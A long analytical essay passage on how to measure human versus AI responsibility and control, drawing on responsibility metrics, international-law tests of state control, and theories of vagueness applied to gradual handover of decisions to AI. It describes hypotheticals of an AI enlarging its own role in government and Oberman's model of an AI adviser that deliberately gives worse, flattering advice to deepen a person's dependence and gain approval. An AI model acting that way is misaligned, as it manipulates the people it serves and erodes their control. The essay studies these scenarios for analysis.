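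### Compared with what?

*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) applies three measures to the same game. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each cooperates with probability 0.75. One measure uses the proportion of the courses considered in which a given result occurs. Another weights each course by its probability. After one round there are four possible courses, and both players cooperate in only one of them. For this result, the first measure therefore starts from 0.25, while the second starts from 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

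The third measure uses entropy to express how fast the number of suitable courses grows as the game gets longer. Mu and Oren added it because probability doesn't always reflect how hard a task is. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success in each round. One task requires it to succeed in every round, and another requires only one success in every hundred rounds. If the game never ends, the probability of never failing is 0 for both tasks, although the second is far easier. The entropy measure gives 0.5 for the first task and almost 1 for the second.

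*Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2024) applies these measures to three kinds of causal responsibility, which it defines formally. An agent has active responsibility if the others couldn't have prevented the outcome but it could have. It has passive responsibility if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else acted as they did. It has contributive responsibility if it belonged to a group that produced the outcome and couldn't have done so without it. The measures diverge as the game goes on, and Mu and Oren take this as evidence that all of them are worth having. That is reasonable if each one measures something different, but then none of them gives the amount of responsibility without qualification.

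The choice of a starting point is even easier to see for physical movement. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) measures how much one vehicle's move reduces the number of safe moves open to another. In the simplest example, two vehicles share a lane. If the first stays where it is, the second has six safe moves. If the first moves one square closer, the second has five, so the first vehicle scores 1/6, or 0.17. If the first moves away, the second has seven safe moves, and the score is −0.17.

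These scores depend on the assumption that vehicles are supposed to stand still. If the rule is instead that every vehicle should move one square to the right, the first vehicle's move follows the rule and its score is 0 by definition, even though the vehicles have done the same thing in both cases. Later work extends the measure to continuous movement, in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), and to groups, in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026).

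The idea applies to advisers as well as cars. Suppose a leader's staff used to bring her twelve workable options and her AI brings her three. Compared with her staff, the AI has removed three-quarters of her choices, even if she picks freely among the rest. But if we think an adviser should bring three options, the AI has removed none.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) measures the blameworthiness of a human-AI system by comparing it with people working alone. The paper uses a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that describe how each part of a system depends on the others. The AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The system's blameworthiness is the amount by which it raises the probability of a bad outcome, compared with leaving every case to people. If people alone would wrongly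 approve 5 percent of licences and the combined system wrongly approves 8 percent, its blameworthiness is 0.03, before a discount for any savings. If the combined system makes fewer mistakes than people would, it is 0.

To assign responsibility for a mistake, Qi and colleagues ask whether a person working alone would have made it too. If not, they hold responsible the AI and the designers of the mechanism that passes cases to the person. If the person would have made the same mistake, they hold her responsible when the AI passed her the case, and the AI and the designers when it didn't. They admit that this last part may seem odd, since passing on the case would have changed nothing, but they argue that a trustworthy AI should ask for help when a person might do better. This is a sensible rule for assigning duties, but it means the result depends on a judgement about what the AI should have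 done as well as a measurement of what it caused.

### Single decisions and tired people

A prosecutor or a parliamentary inquiry may want to know about one disastrous licence rather than a year's average. Douer and Meyer's original formula can't be used for this, because it relies on entropy, which is calculated from probabilities that can't be determined from a single event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two other measures.

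The first measure concerns where the person's information came from. Suppose the AI's evidence alone would make a consignment 10 percent likely to be dangerous, the leader's evidence alone would make it 60 percent likely, and all the evidence together makes it 20 percent likely. The final estimate is much closer to the AI's, so the leader's share of the information is well below half. If the AI's evidence and hers had given the same estimate, the formula would set her share at 0.5, which is again a convention for dividing the share when the two agree.

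The second measure is how reasonable the person's action was, given what she knew. It is 1 for the best available action and gets smaller as an action's expected value falls further below the best. The formula uses an exponential, so someone has to choose the unit of value first. If approving a licence was one unit worse than refusing it, approving scores 0.37. If we make the unit ten times smaller, the same difference is ten units, and approving scores less than 0.0001. Without a fixed unit, the measure can rank actions but can't show how unreasonable any one of them was.

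People also change over time, which the original formula doesn't allow for. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) models decisions in which the person's ability to spot the right answer varies. Saad and Meyer find that a machine must be very good at the task to influence people much, and that even then it is unlikely to sway a person who is also good at it. But the balance is sensitive to fatigue and other changes in the person, and they call the result a "Responsibility Cliff". A leader with the same AI and the same authority all day could therefore have a large share in the morning and a small one by late evening.

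### A larger share can mean less control

The numbers are most useful when we keep to one measure and watch how it changes. If the leader goes from rejecting 10 percent of recommendations to rejecting 1 percent, her share falls from 0.47 to 0.08 on Douer and Meyer's formula and from 0.73 to 0.54 on the averaged version. Anyone worried about humans gradually giving up decisions would learn something from either measure. An auditor could also compare two designs for the same committee, or find that an official who formally approves everything adds almost nothing.

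It is much harder to get from a share to a controller. With departures at 10 percent, the leader has less than half on one method and more than half on the other, and more data of the same kind wouldn't remove the disagreement. If we want to say that whoever has more than half is in control, we need a reason to prefer one method, and the formulas don't supply it. (Tests of control that ask different questions, such as who could have stopped an outcome, can disagree as well.)

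Even if everyone agreed on a method, a large share wouldn't show that a person was getting what she wanted. Suppose the AI recommends yes on half of all export licences and, as before, catches 96 of every 100 dangerous consignments. A leader who signs whatever it recommends keeps those 96 in the country, and by Douer and Meyer's formula her share is 0. The bored leader with her coin overturns about 10 of the 96 correct refusals and, on average, catches less than one of the AI's four mistakes by luck, so only about 87 stay. Her share is 0.47, but her degree of control over dangerous exports is 0.87, compared with 0.96 for the leader who always follows the AI.

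## What if different tests name different controllers?

A human or an AI can make a large share of the decisions without controlling the result, so we need a test for identifying the controller. At least four tests sound reasonable. Under the goal test, the controller is whoever set the goal that the outcome served. Under the stopping test, it is whoever could have stopped the outcome once it was under way. Under the choice test, it is whoever made a choice about the matter when choosing differently would have changed the outcome. Under the execution test, it is whoever carried the outcome out.

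These tests often agree. Suppose a firm wants to export machine tools that could help someone build missiles. The leader wants to keep dangerous goods in the country, so she reads the file and decides to refuse before she looks at the AI's recommendation. The AI also recommends refusal, but she would have refused whatever it recommended. She signs the refusal and phones the head of customs herself. By all four tests, she controls the outcome, because she set the goal, could have changed her mind at any point, made the only choice that mattered, and did the work.

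Now suppose the leader asks for shorter hospital queues without new debt, and lets the AI carry out its own plans. The AI decides to close a small town's maternity ward. A week before the closure takes effect, it appears in a list on her desk. By then the AI can no longer withdraw it, but she can. She doesn't read the list that week, so the AI reassigns the midwives, cancels the bookings and shuts the ward. The goal and stopping tests name the leader, while the choice and execution tests name the AI.

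One could argue that leaving the list unread was also a choice. If it was, the choice test names both the leader and the AI, because the ward would have stayed open if she had read the list and cancelled the closure. The tests still conflict, even though everyone knows exactly who did what, because the goal test names only the leader and the execution test names only the AI.

### One bullet or two

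Bernstein's *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy* describes a similar conflict about causes. Two assassins, Suzy and Billy, shoot their victim at the same moment. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, he is so strong that it takes both bullets to kill him. The question is whether each assassin contributes more to the death when one bullet is enough or when it takes two.

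It depends on what we mean by a cause. On a "production" concept, a cause brings about its effect by passing energy to it. When one bullet is enough, each assassin supplies all the energy needed to kill the victim, and when it takes two, each supplies only half. So each contributes more when one bullet is enough. On a "dependence" concept, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. When one bullet is enough, the victim would have died even if Suzy had not fired. When it takes two, she could have saved him by holding her fire, and so could Billy. So each contributes more when it takes two. (Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the same ranking as dependence, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for each assassin when one bullet is enough and 1 when it takes two.)

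Bernstein concludes that it is indeterminate which assassins contributed more, but she thinks the trouble lies in our language and not in the world. In principle, someone could measure how much energy each bullet passed to the victim. It is also definitely true or definitely false that he would have lived if Billy had not fired. Each concept gives an exact answer, and the only thing left unsettled is which of them "contributed more" refers to. If we spoke more precisely, we would say which kind of causation we meant. (She thinks that certain failures to act are different, and leave the world itself unsettled.)

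Her description of production needs qualifying. If the guns and bullets are the same in both versions, each bullet may pass on the same amount of energy. If so, each assassin contributes the same number of joules in both versions, and only the fraction of the lethal amount differs. This third ranking is a tie, which makes it even more important to say what we are comparing.

Approval rules can produce the same conflict. Suppose an export licence takes effect if either the leader or the AI approves it, until parliament requires both to approve. Both approve a shipment of pumps under the old rule and an identical shipment under the new one. The AI contributed more to the first shipment if the test is whether its approval was enough without the leader's, but more to the second if the test is whether the shipment could have left without the AI's approval. A minister could correctly say that the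 reform reduced the AI's power to approve exports, and her opponent could correctly say that it gave the AI a veto.

Bernstein's cases are limited evidence about control, because Suzy and Billy are equals in each version and the disagreement is about how much they contributed, not about which of them was in charge. But her diagnosis also applies to the maternity ward case. The leader set the goal and the AI chose the ward. Both are plain facts, and the word "controlled" doesn't specify which one we are asking about.

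### When does a state control an army?

Courts have had to choose between tests of control when much more was at stake. In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua accused the contras of killing, torturing and kidnapping civilians, and said the United States was responsible. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the biggest contra force. For at least part of the war, the contras could not have carried out their most important operations without American support.

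The Court still refused to treat the contras' acts as acts of the United States. It required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the alleged abuses took place. Even a decisive American role in choosing the contras' targets and planning their whole campaign was not enough, because the contras could have committed such abuses without American control.

The Court also considered something close to the stopping test. A committee of Congress had reported that the United States could control the contras only by ending its aid. The Court thought the contras' dependence on this aid gave the United States potentially a great deal of control, but it saw no clear evidence that the United States had actually exercised enough of it. The contras went on fighting after the United States stopped authorising military aid in October 1984.

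Thirteen years later the ICTY (1999), the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, rejected this test. It was hearing an appeal in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. Some of the charges against him could succeed only if the war in Bosnia was international. Yugoslavia's army had formally withdrawn in May 1992, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting on Yugoslavia's behalf after that.

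The judges held that "overall control" was enough for an organised armed group. A state has overall control if it not only pays for and equips the group but also helps plan or coordinate its military activity, even if it doesn't order any particular operation. They reasoned that members of an army normally follow its chain of command, so a state that controls the army as a whole doesn't have to instruct each unit. For a lone individual or a loosely organised crowd, they still required specific instructions from the state, or its public approval afterwards. They found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army.

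The appeals judges noted that the trial majority and the trial judge who dissented appeared to accept the same facts and to disagree only about their legal meaning.

When Bosnia sued Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice (2007) kept its own test, which required proof of effective control over each operation in which the crimes took place. It rejected Bosnia's argument that the judges should ask about control over the whole body of operations because genocide consists of many separate acts. The Court also rejected overall control as a test of a state's responsibility. A state answers only for its own conduct, and the Court said this test would stretch the connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

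The Court also had a third, more demanding test. If a group depends completely on a state, the state is responsible for everything the group does in that role, without proof that it controlled each operation. The Bosnian Serbs did not meet this test. Their leaders had disagreed with the authorities in Belgrade about strategy, which the Court took as a sign of some real independence. The tribunal thought that "dependence and control" and "effective control" in the 1986 judgment were a single test, but the Court treated them as two.

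The Court said that the tribunal's overall control test may well be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, though it took no position on this. The tribunal had said that the same test must logically apply when deciding whether a state is responsible for a particular act. The Court disagreed, because a state's involvement in a war and its responsibility for a particular act are very different matters.

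The two courts disagreed about what makes a war international. The tribunal considered the war international if the Bosnian Serb army acted on Yugoslavia's behalf. A court must establish the same thing before it can hold Yugoslavia responsible for what the army did, so it would be odd to use two tests. The Court asked how deeply another state was involved. A state can be deeply involved in a war without being responsible for a specific massacre. The Court's point about logic therefore holds only if such involvement can make a war international even when the army's acts are not the state's own.

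### Separate questions

The Court's reply suggests that, in general, different tests may answer different questions, so their results don't have to conflict. A voter who wants to know whether the leader kept her promise about hospital queues has to know what goals she set. Campaigners trying to save the next ward need to know who can stop a closure. An engineer who wonders why the AI picked this town rather than another will look at how it chose, and a midwife who received the wrong notice period will ask who sent the letters. They can all get true answers, even though some answers are "the leader" and others "the AI".

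The Srebrenica case shows why it can be useful to separate the questions. The International Court of Justice did not hold Serbia responsible for committing the genocide. But it did find that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, according to the press release on the judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007). A state can fail in its duty to stop a crime without having controlled the people who committed it.

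The ICTY judges described a similar case from Tehran, where students stormed the American embassy in 1979 and took hostages. The International Court of Justice did not treat the students as agents of Iran during the initial attack, because it lacked proof that anyone in authority had told them to attack. It still held Iran responsible for failing to prevent the attack. Iran's leaders later endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the court treated the students as acting for the state from then on.

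According to the tribunal, a state can even become responsible for an individual's act by publicly approving it afterwards. But approving an act afterwards doesn't give anyone control over it. So some of these legal tests help decide who must answer for an act, whether or not that party controlled it at the time. A government could likewise make the leader answer for every ward her AI closes, and that rule would be sensible even if she had controlled none of the closures.

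People who write about AI also mix up different questions about control. Chin and colleagues observe that "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. They ask instead whether people can still achieve what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. A government that could switch off its hospital AI at any time would still control the AI, but it would have lost control of the hospital queues if it could not shorten them with or without the AI.

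Separating the questions works only if they are separate, and the tribunal denied that they are. It also doesn't help much when a decision requires a single answer. The tribunal had to either apply the rules for international wars to Tadić or not apply them. A ministry that has to record each closure as either a human decision or an AI decision can't record four answers.

### One right test

One of the tests may be correct and the others mistaken. The execution test, at least, is a poor guide on its own. The porter who wheels the last bed out of the maternity ward helps carry out the closure, but nobody would say he controlled it.

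A definition of control can further reduce the number of plausible tests. Chin and colleagues propose that control means setting goals and reliably achieving them. By that definition, the leader can control the queues, but she had no goal for this particular ward. The AI chose the ward, but it may not be goal-directed enough to control anything. So if we accept the definition, we have good reason to distrust the execution test, but no reason to prefer the choice test to the stopping test for the ward.

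Each court defended its own test as the right one for state responsibility. The ICTY judges worried that under a strict test, a state could give an army money and plans, avoid issuing specific orders and then deny responsibility. The International Court of Justice worried that a loose test would blame states for what other people did. The choice between the tests depends partly on which mistake is worse, and further facts about the Bosnian Serb army would not settle that.

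The courts also relied on existing law. The tribunal's decisive reason was that other courts had accepted less control than the 1986 test required. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, had held Turkey responsible for the acts of the authorities in northern Cyprus without asking whether Turkey controlled their policies in detail. The International Court of Justice replied that its own test reflected customary law, the rules that states accept through their practice. If either argument succeeded, it could make one test correct in law.

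In most conversations about who controlled something, no body of law determines which test to use. Bernstein says we likewise have no independent criterion for choosing between production and dependence when we ask what caused something. She adds that courts often switch between them as the case seems to require. A ministry can have good reasons for choosing one test for its records, but people elsewhere who use the word "control" differently are not mistaken about the ward.

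### Counting the tests

If no single test is right, we might combine them. We could count a party as a controller if it passes any of the four tests. The International Court of Justice applies a rule of this form to armed groups, whose acts count as a state's if they act on the state's instructions, under its direction, or under its control. In the maternity ward, such a rule would make both the leader and the AI controllers. If we instead require a party to pass all four tests, neither is a controller. Both rules are clear, but we can't use either to decide which of the two was in control.

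We could also go by the majority. For the ward, the tests tie two to two. If we leave out the execution test, the leader wins two to one, but if we leave out the goal test instead, the AI wins two to one. The verdict therefore depends on which tests we include, and going by the majority gives us no way to choose them.

Disagreement between the tests is a bigger problem when we want to say which of several arrangements leaves people with the most control. Suppose a government uses three of the tests to compare three ways of running its hospitals with AI.

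| Arrangement | Goals set by people, out of 10 | Decisions people could stop in time, out of 100 | Orders people carry out, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 6 | 90 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 90 |

The goal test ranks the three arrangements A, B, C, the stopping test ranks them B, C, A, and the execution test ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent by itself, but the majority ranking is circular. A beats B on goals and execution, B beats C on goals and stopping, and C beats A on stopping and execution.

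A government that relied on this method could reform its hospitals in an endless cycle. Starting from B, it could move to A, then to C, then back to B. Each move would seem to give people more control, and the government could announce that they had gained it on two of the three tests. After the third move, the hospitals would be run exactly as they were at the start.

An official could also choose the winner by choosing the order of the comparisons, because the arrangement she leaves out of the first comparison always wins. If she compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If she starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B.

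A circle needs at least three options. It can't arise when three tests of one outcome each name either the human or the AI, because one of the two must have a majority. Adding up the figures instead of counting tests would also avoid a circle, but someone would still have to decide how much each test matters. If we turn the goals into percentages and weigh all three tests equally, every arrangement averages 60. If we count stopping twice, B comes out ahead with 67.5, followed by C with 60 and A with 52.5.

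The circle doesn't prove that there is no fact about which arrangement leaves people with the most control, because a bad method can fail to find a fact that exists. But anyone who thinks there is such a fact needs another way to find it.

### When there is no answer

Conflicting tests often mean that the question is unclear. A woman from the small town might ask who closed her maternity ward. If she wants it to reopen, she needs to know who can reverse the closure, and that is the leader. If she wants to know why her town lost its ward and the next town kept one, she needs to know who chose between them, and that is the AI. Once she explains why she is asking, she can get her answer, and it no longer matters to her that a different test names someone else.

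Asking people what they mean doesn't always help. Suppose one newspaper prints the headline "AI closes maternity ward" and another prints "Prime minister closes maternity ward". A reader who knows everything about the closure asks which headline is right. She isn't trying to reopen the ward, blame anyone or repair the AI, and she has no special sense of "closes" in mind. If ordinary usage doesn't favour either headline, then nothing makes one right and the other wrong. This is indeterminacy in language, like the question about the assassins. Unlike the woman, who had something particular in mind and could tell us what it was, the reader has nothing more to explain.

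Someone who holds the determinate view could accept all this and reply that the question "which headline is right?" is underspecified. To refute the view, we would have to find a case in which we have chosen a test and there is nothing more to find out, but we still can't tell whom the test names. For example, the leader might have glanced at the list, half noticed the name of the town and turned the page. If we use the choice test, we need to know whether she made a choice about the ward, and we might not be able to tell even with a perfect record of what went through her mind.

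## Is there a point at which human control becomes AI control?

The leader who half noticed the town's name is a borderline case of someone who made a choice. "Control" has borderline cases too, and we can produce many of them by imagining that she hands her 1,000 matters over to AI one at a time.

Suppose that once she hands a matter over she never sees it again, and the AI decides it in whatever way best enlarges its own role in government. Suppose too that the matters are about equally important. The following argument then looks sound:

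1. A leader who has handed over no matters is in control of the government's decisions.
2. If a leader who has handed over *n* matters is in control, so is a leader who has handed over *n* + 1.
3. Therefore, a leader who has handed over all 1,000 matters is in control.

The first line is true, and the third is absurd because by then she decides nothing. The reasoning is simple, since it only applies the second line 1,000 times. So the second line, the step premise, is probably false. But it is hard to see how one more parking fine or minor appointment could end her control.

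This is a sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle probably goes back to Eubulides in the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and one more grain never seems to make the difference, so a million grains are not a heap. The argument also works in reverse. If the AI is in control when it decides all 1,000 matters, and giving one back to the leader never ends its control, then it is still in control when the leader decides everything.

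One could object that some real matters are more important than others, and that her control ends on the day she gives up the army. But she could hand over the army one battalion at a time.

Governments may be tempted to accept the step premise in practice. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington observes that people reason this way about unwelcome chores, because it never seems to matter whether they do them today or tomorrow. A cabinet could put off limiting its AI for the same reason. Yet if we reject the step premise, there seems to be an exact number of matters, say 412, that a leader can hand over and still be in control, but handing over one more ends that control.

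### A line nobody can find

Epistemicists accept that there is such a number. They hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover, so the step premise is false. Suppose the leader decides everything in 2030 and hands over 50 more matters each New Year's Day, so that the AI decides all of them by 2050. If the boundary lies between 412 and 413, "humans were in control" is true of the leader in 2038, when she has handed over 400 matters, and false of her in 2039, when she has handed over 450.

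Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, explains why we can't find the boundary. What a word means depends on how all its speakers are disposed to use it, and nobody knows all those dispositions or how they combine to fix a boundary. Knowledge also needs a margin for error. Someone who says the leader is in control at 412 is right, but would have said the same at 413 and been wrong. The speaker is right by luck, and so doesn't know that the leader is in control. On this view, we can know that a leader who has handed over *n* matters is in control only if a leader who has handed over *n* + 1 is in control too. This principle is so similar to the step premise that the two are easily confused.

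Many philosophers find it very hard to believe that our loose habits of speech could put a boundary at 412. People have had little practice in applying "in control" to governments run partly by AI. Epistemicists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains, that usage need not set the boundary by itself. If one boundary is more natural than its neighbours, a word can have that boundary without anyone deciding that it should. Williamson adds that if nothing makes a statement true, it is false.

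Someone can decide most matters without reliably getting what they want, so even the most obvious boundary, 500 or half the matters, may not be where human control becomes AI control. Williamson's addition implies that if nothing makes it true that the leader was in control in 2039, and nothing makes it true that the AI was, then both statements are false. So even someone who believes in sharp boundaries could have to say that nobody was in control.

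Hartry Field raises a different difficulty. In his view, nobody rational could fear having just crossed the line into old age. The leader would seem equally odd if she worried that today's parking fine was the one that ended her control. An epistemicist can answer with a bet. Suppose she bets, for each of the 1,000 handovers, that it won't be the one that ends her control. If she won every bet, she would never have lost control, so she must lose one. But this assumes that every bet has a winner, which Williamson's opponents deny.

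### Every acceptable line

Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine's 1975 work, think our usage leaves the boundary open. We can make "in control" precise in many acceptable ways, and none is the right one. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither true nor false.

Suppose we may acceptably draw the line between human and AI control anywhere from 300 to 600 matters handed over. "Humans were in control" is then true of 2032, when the leader has handed over 100 matters, and false of 2046, when she has handed over 800. It is neither true nor false of 2039, when the total is between 300 and 600.

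The step premise comes out false, because wherever we draw the line, some handover crosses it. But which handover crosses it depends on where we draw the line. So it is true that some handover ends the leader's control, but it is not true of any particular handover that it does.

Supervaluationists say that there is a last matter the leader can safely hand over, but when pressed they deny that there is a sharp threshold. Critics find this dishonest. Supervaluationists reply that a threshold is sharp only if some particular number can truly be called the last, and that no number can. The reply is consistent, but it means that "there is a last number" can be true even though it isn't true of any particular number that it is the last, which is not what we expect. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, accepts such oddities because she thinks it does better overall than its rivals. Another drawback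 is that showing a statement is not true no longer shows that it is false. For example, a critic could prove that it isn't true that humans were in control in 2039 without proving that they weren't.

The same feature affects claims about joint outcomes. Suppose every acceptable way of drawing the line gives control to the leader on one side of it and to the AI on the other. In 2039, a line at 500 puts the leader in control, and a line at 400 puts the AI in control. "Either the leader or the AI was in control" is true on every line, so it is true. But neither "the leader was in control" nor "the AI was in control" is true, because each is false on one of these lines.

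This justifies asking people to pick "human" or "AI" in the middle years only if one of the two must be right. That requires the leader to lose control at exactly the point where the AI gains it. The meaning of "control" doesn't guarantee this, because we could draw one line for where the leader loses control and another for where the AI gains it.

| Way of drawing the lines | Leader in control in 2039? | AI in control in 2039? | At least one? | Exactly one? |
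|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, at 400 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One line, at 500 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leader up to 350, AI from 550 | No | No | No | No |
| Leader up to 550, AI from 350 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If we accept only single lines between the leader's control and the AI's, "either the leader or the AI is in control" is true. If we also accept the gap between 350 and 550, where nobody is in control, this statement is true on some ways of drawing the lines and false on others, so it is no longer simply true. If we add the overlap instead, where both are in control, "at least one of them is in control" is still true but "exactly one of them is in control" is not, and someone who has to pick a single label needs the second to be true.

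Both the gap, where neither party has control, and the overlap, where both do, are reasonable. On Chin and colleagues' definition, several parties can lose control together, and nothing rules out two parties both reliably getting what they want. However we draw the lines, the leader either was or wasn't in control in 2039, but if she wasn't, it doesn't follow that the AI was.

### Partly true

Degree theorists think that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose, for simplicity, that "the leader is in control" loses 0.001 of its truth with each matter she hands over. It is then completely true in 2030, 0.55 true in 2039 and completely false in 2050.

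A common version of the degree theory uses Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, in which an "if" statement falls short of complete truth by however much less true its second half is than its first. "If she is in control at 412, she is in control at 413" is therefore 0.999 true. This explains well why the step premise is so tempting, since each step is almost completely true. But the tiny losses of truth over a thousand steps add up to a completely false conclusion. Some degree theorists reject the step premise because it is not completely true. Others say the reasoning is invalid, because a valid argument should never have a conclusion less true than its least true premise.

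Degrees of truth are different from degrees of control. If one leader stops 98 of every 100 dangerous shipments and another stops 99, the second has more control. But it may be completely true that both are in control, just as it can be completely true that two men are tall when one is taller than the other.

The common version of degree theory gives implausible results for "and" and "or". It gives an "and" statement the truth of its less true half. If "the leader was in control in 2039" is 0.55 true, then "she was in control in 2039 and she wasn't" is 0.45 true, though it sounds like a plain contradiction. An "or" statement gets the truth of its truer half. If "the AI was in control" is 0.45 true, "either the leader or the AI was in control" is still only 0.55 true. But people say "either the leader or the AI" because it is safer than naming one of them. Edgington's degree theory avoids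 this by calculating degrees much as we calculate probabilities. If exactly one of them can be in control, the "or" statement gets the sum of 0.55 and 0.45, which is 1.

It is also unclear why the figure for 2039 should be 0.55 rather than 0.56. Mark Sainsbury complains that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", since a theory with infinitely many degrees replaces one artificial boundary with infinitely many. A degree theorist can reply that a polygon becomes a better model of a circle as we add sides, even though each side is straight. That is a fair defence of the numbers as a model, but it means we shouldn't treat 0.55 as a discovery about 2039. A single scale may also be too simple, because control can be more effective in one arrangement and more extensive in another.

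### Where does the borderline begin?

It is unclear exactly when day ends or twilight begins. Similarly, if it is borderline whether humans are in control once they have handed 300 to 600 matters over to AI, it seems arbitrary to call 299 a clear case of human control. So "borderline" has borderline cases too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

This is a serious problem for a supervaluationist who lists the acceptable lines. If 300 is acceptable and 299 is not, the sharp boundary has only moved, and we can build a new sorites argument about which lines are acceptable. The problem is less serious for epistemicists, because they think the edge of the borderline cases is just another boundary that we can't find.

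Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, deny that higher-order vagueness is real. One piece of evidence is that ordinary speakers don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" because the repetition is confusing, not because it is meaningless, and that they avoid repeating "million" for the same reason. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that those who call higher-order vagueness incoherent or illusory have confused two kinds of borderline borderline case.

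If higher-order vagueness is real, a supervaluationist can admit that "acceptable" is vague too and stop looking for an exact list. That seems the most sensible course, though the theory then describes vagueness in vague words. We also can't always tell whether a year belongs among the doubtful ones, so the range from 300 to 600 is only a convenience.

### A line in the world

All three theories imply that thinking about the word "control" won't reveal exactly which matter ended the leader's control, but perhaps studying governments could. Similarly, an anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs to where they stop, though many people would assume that the question has no answer.

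For AI, the natural candidate is a tipping point, after which the handover speeds up or can no longer be stopped. Kulveit and colleagues list "key thresholds or tipping points" in the loss of human influence as an open research question, and don't say where they lie. But they do distinguish a stage of relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, from one of absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. The distinction is useful, but "struggle" is vague too, and people could lose control of an economy long before they went hungry.

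Kulveit and colleagues also draw a simplified graph of wages as AI takes over more tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. An economist could find the peak in the data, but it marks only when wages start to fall. Workers might lose most of their political influence before then or keep it for years afterwards.

Others assume that a tipping point exists. Jedlička describes a scenario by Krook (2025) in which human autonomy slowly declines until humanity loses control of society to AI systems. Jedlička expects a less orderly path, which may branch, reverse or suddenly change direction because of how people react to the prospect of advanced AI. If he is right, a society could cross the same threshold several times.

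### An adviser that only talks

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, has built a mathematical model of a gradual loss of control. A person makes decisions round after round, and an AI can only advise her. She follows the advice with probability ε, her reliance, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The AI's own messages can change her reliance:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

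Here η is how strongly a message builds dependence, perhaps by flattering her, and δ is how quickly dependence fades.

The AI's reward is her approval, and she approves more readily as she comes to rely on it. In each round it can give either its most helpful answer or a slightly worse one that makes her more dependent. The worse answer gets less approval now but more in later rounds, so it is the better choice for the AI only if the AI gives enough weight to future approval.

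Oberman measures the person's power by what she can guarantee whatever the AI says. In his simplest example, she would always choose a valuable task if left alone, but the AI can steer her towards a worthless one. If her reliance on the AI is ε, she can guarantee a fraction 1 − ε of the full value, so when her reliance rises from 0.40 to 0.41, her guarantee falls from 60 to 59 percent. In the general model, too, her loss can never exceed a fixed multiple of her reliance.

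The model has a sharp transition in what the AI has reason to do, rather than in who has control. Suppose the human's reliance on the AI resets to 0 at the end of each session. With one choice of numbers, the AI's best policy is never to build dependence in sessions of 15 rounds, but to do so in sessions of 16. We calculated that in 16 rounds it sends just one message that builds dependence, in the first round, which raises her reliance to 0.01. She can still guarantee 99 percent of the value, so it would be absurd to say that the AI is in control in a session of 16 rounds but not in one of 15.

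If we remove the resets and assume that dependence never fades, the same AI builds dependence for 64 rounds, until her reliance reaches about 0.47. No round adds more than 0.01. This is a sorites series, and nothing in the formulas marks any one round as the point at which she loses control. The formulas also show what is wrong with approving an adviser because no single message can do much. Oberman proves that every message passes a check that limits its effect on her behaviour to what her current reliance permits, even as that reliance keeps growing.

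The model is a proof about an idealised adviser and includes no data on real ones. The person can only follow the advice or ignore it, so she can't learn from it and form a better plan of her own. Her reliance depends on how the AI cultivates it, not on whether the advice is good. Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature, but it is enough to show that a process can have an exact tipping point even when the person's control declines smoothly.

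### When reversibility makes a good line

A tipping point, where a process starts to behave differently, can be far from a boundary of the concept of control, where "in control" stops being true. Suppose that once the leader has handed over 50 matters, rival governments do the same, and from then on stopping would put her at too great a disadvantage. The tipping point is at 50, but she still decides the other 950 matters and is clearly in control that year. Someone could truthfully say in 2031 that she is in control and is going to lose it.

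Reversibility is a more promising place to draw a line, because it often matters more than who has control today. Kulveit and colleagues most fear a loss of influence that is "effectively irreversible". If people can take decisions back, they can correct the mistake of a bad year under AI control.

But irreversibility doesn't always mean that an AI is in control. In another of Oberman's examples, the world can fall from a good state into a bad one, and neither the person nor the AI can bring it back. Suppose a rule holds the person's reliance on the AI at 0.10 and the AI always steers towards the bad state. The chance that the world is still in the good state after *t* rounds is 0.9 to the power *t*, which falls below 1 percent after 44 rounds. The round in which the world falls is an exact point of no return, but from then on nobody, including the AI, controls which state the world is in.

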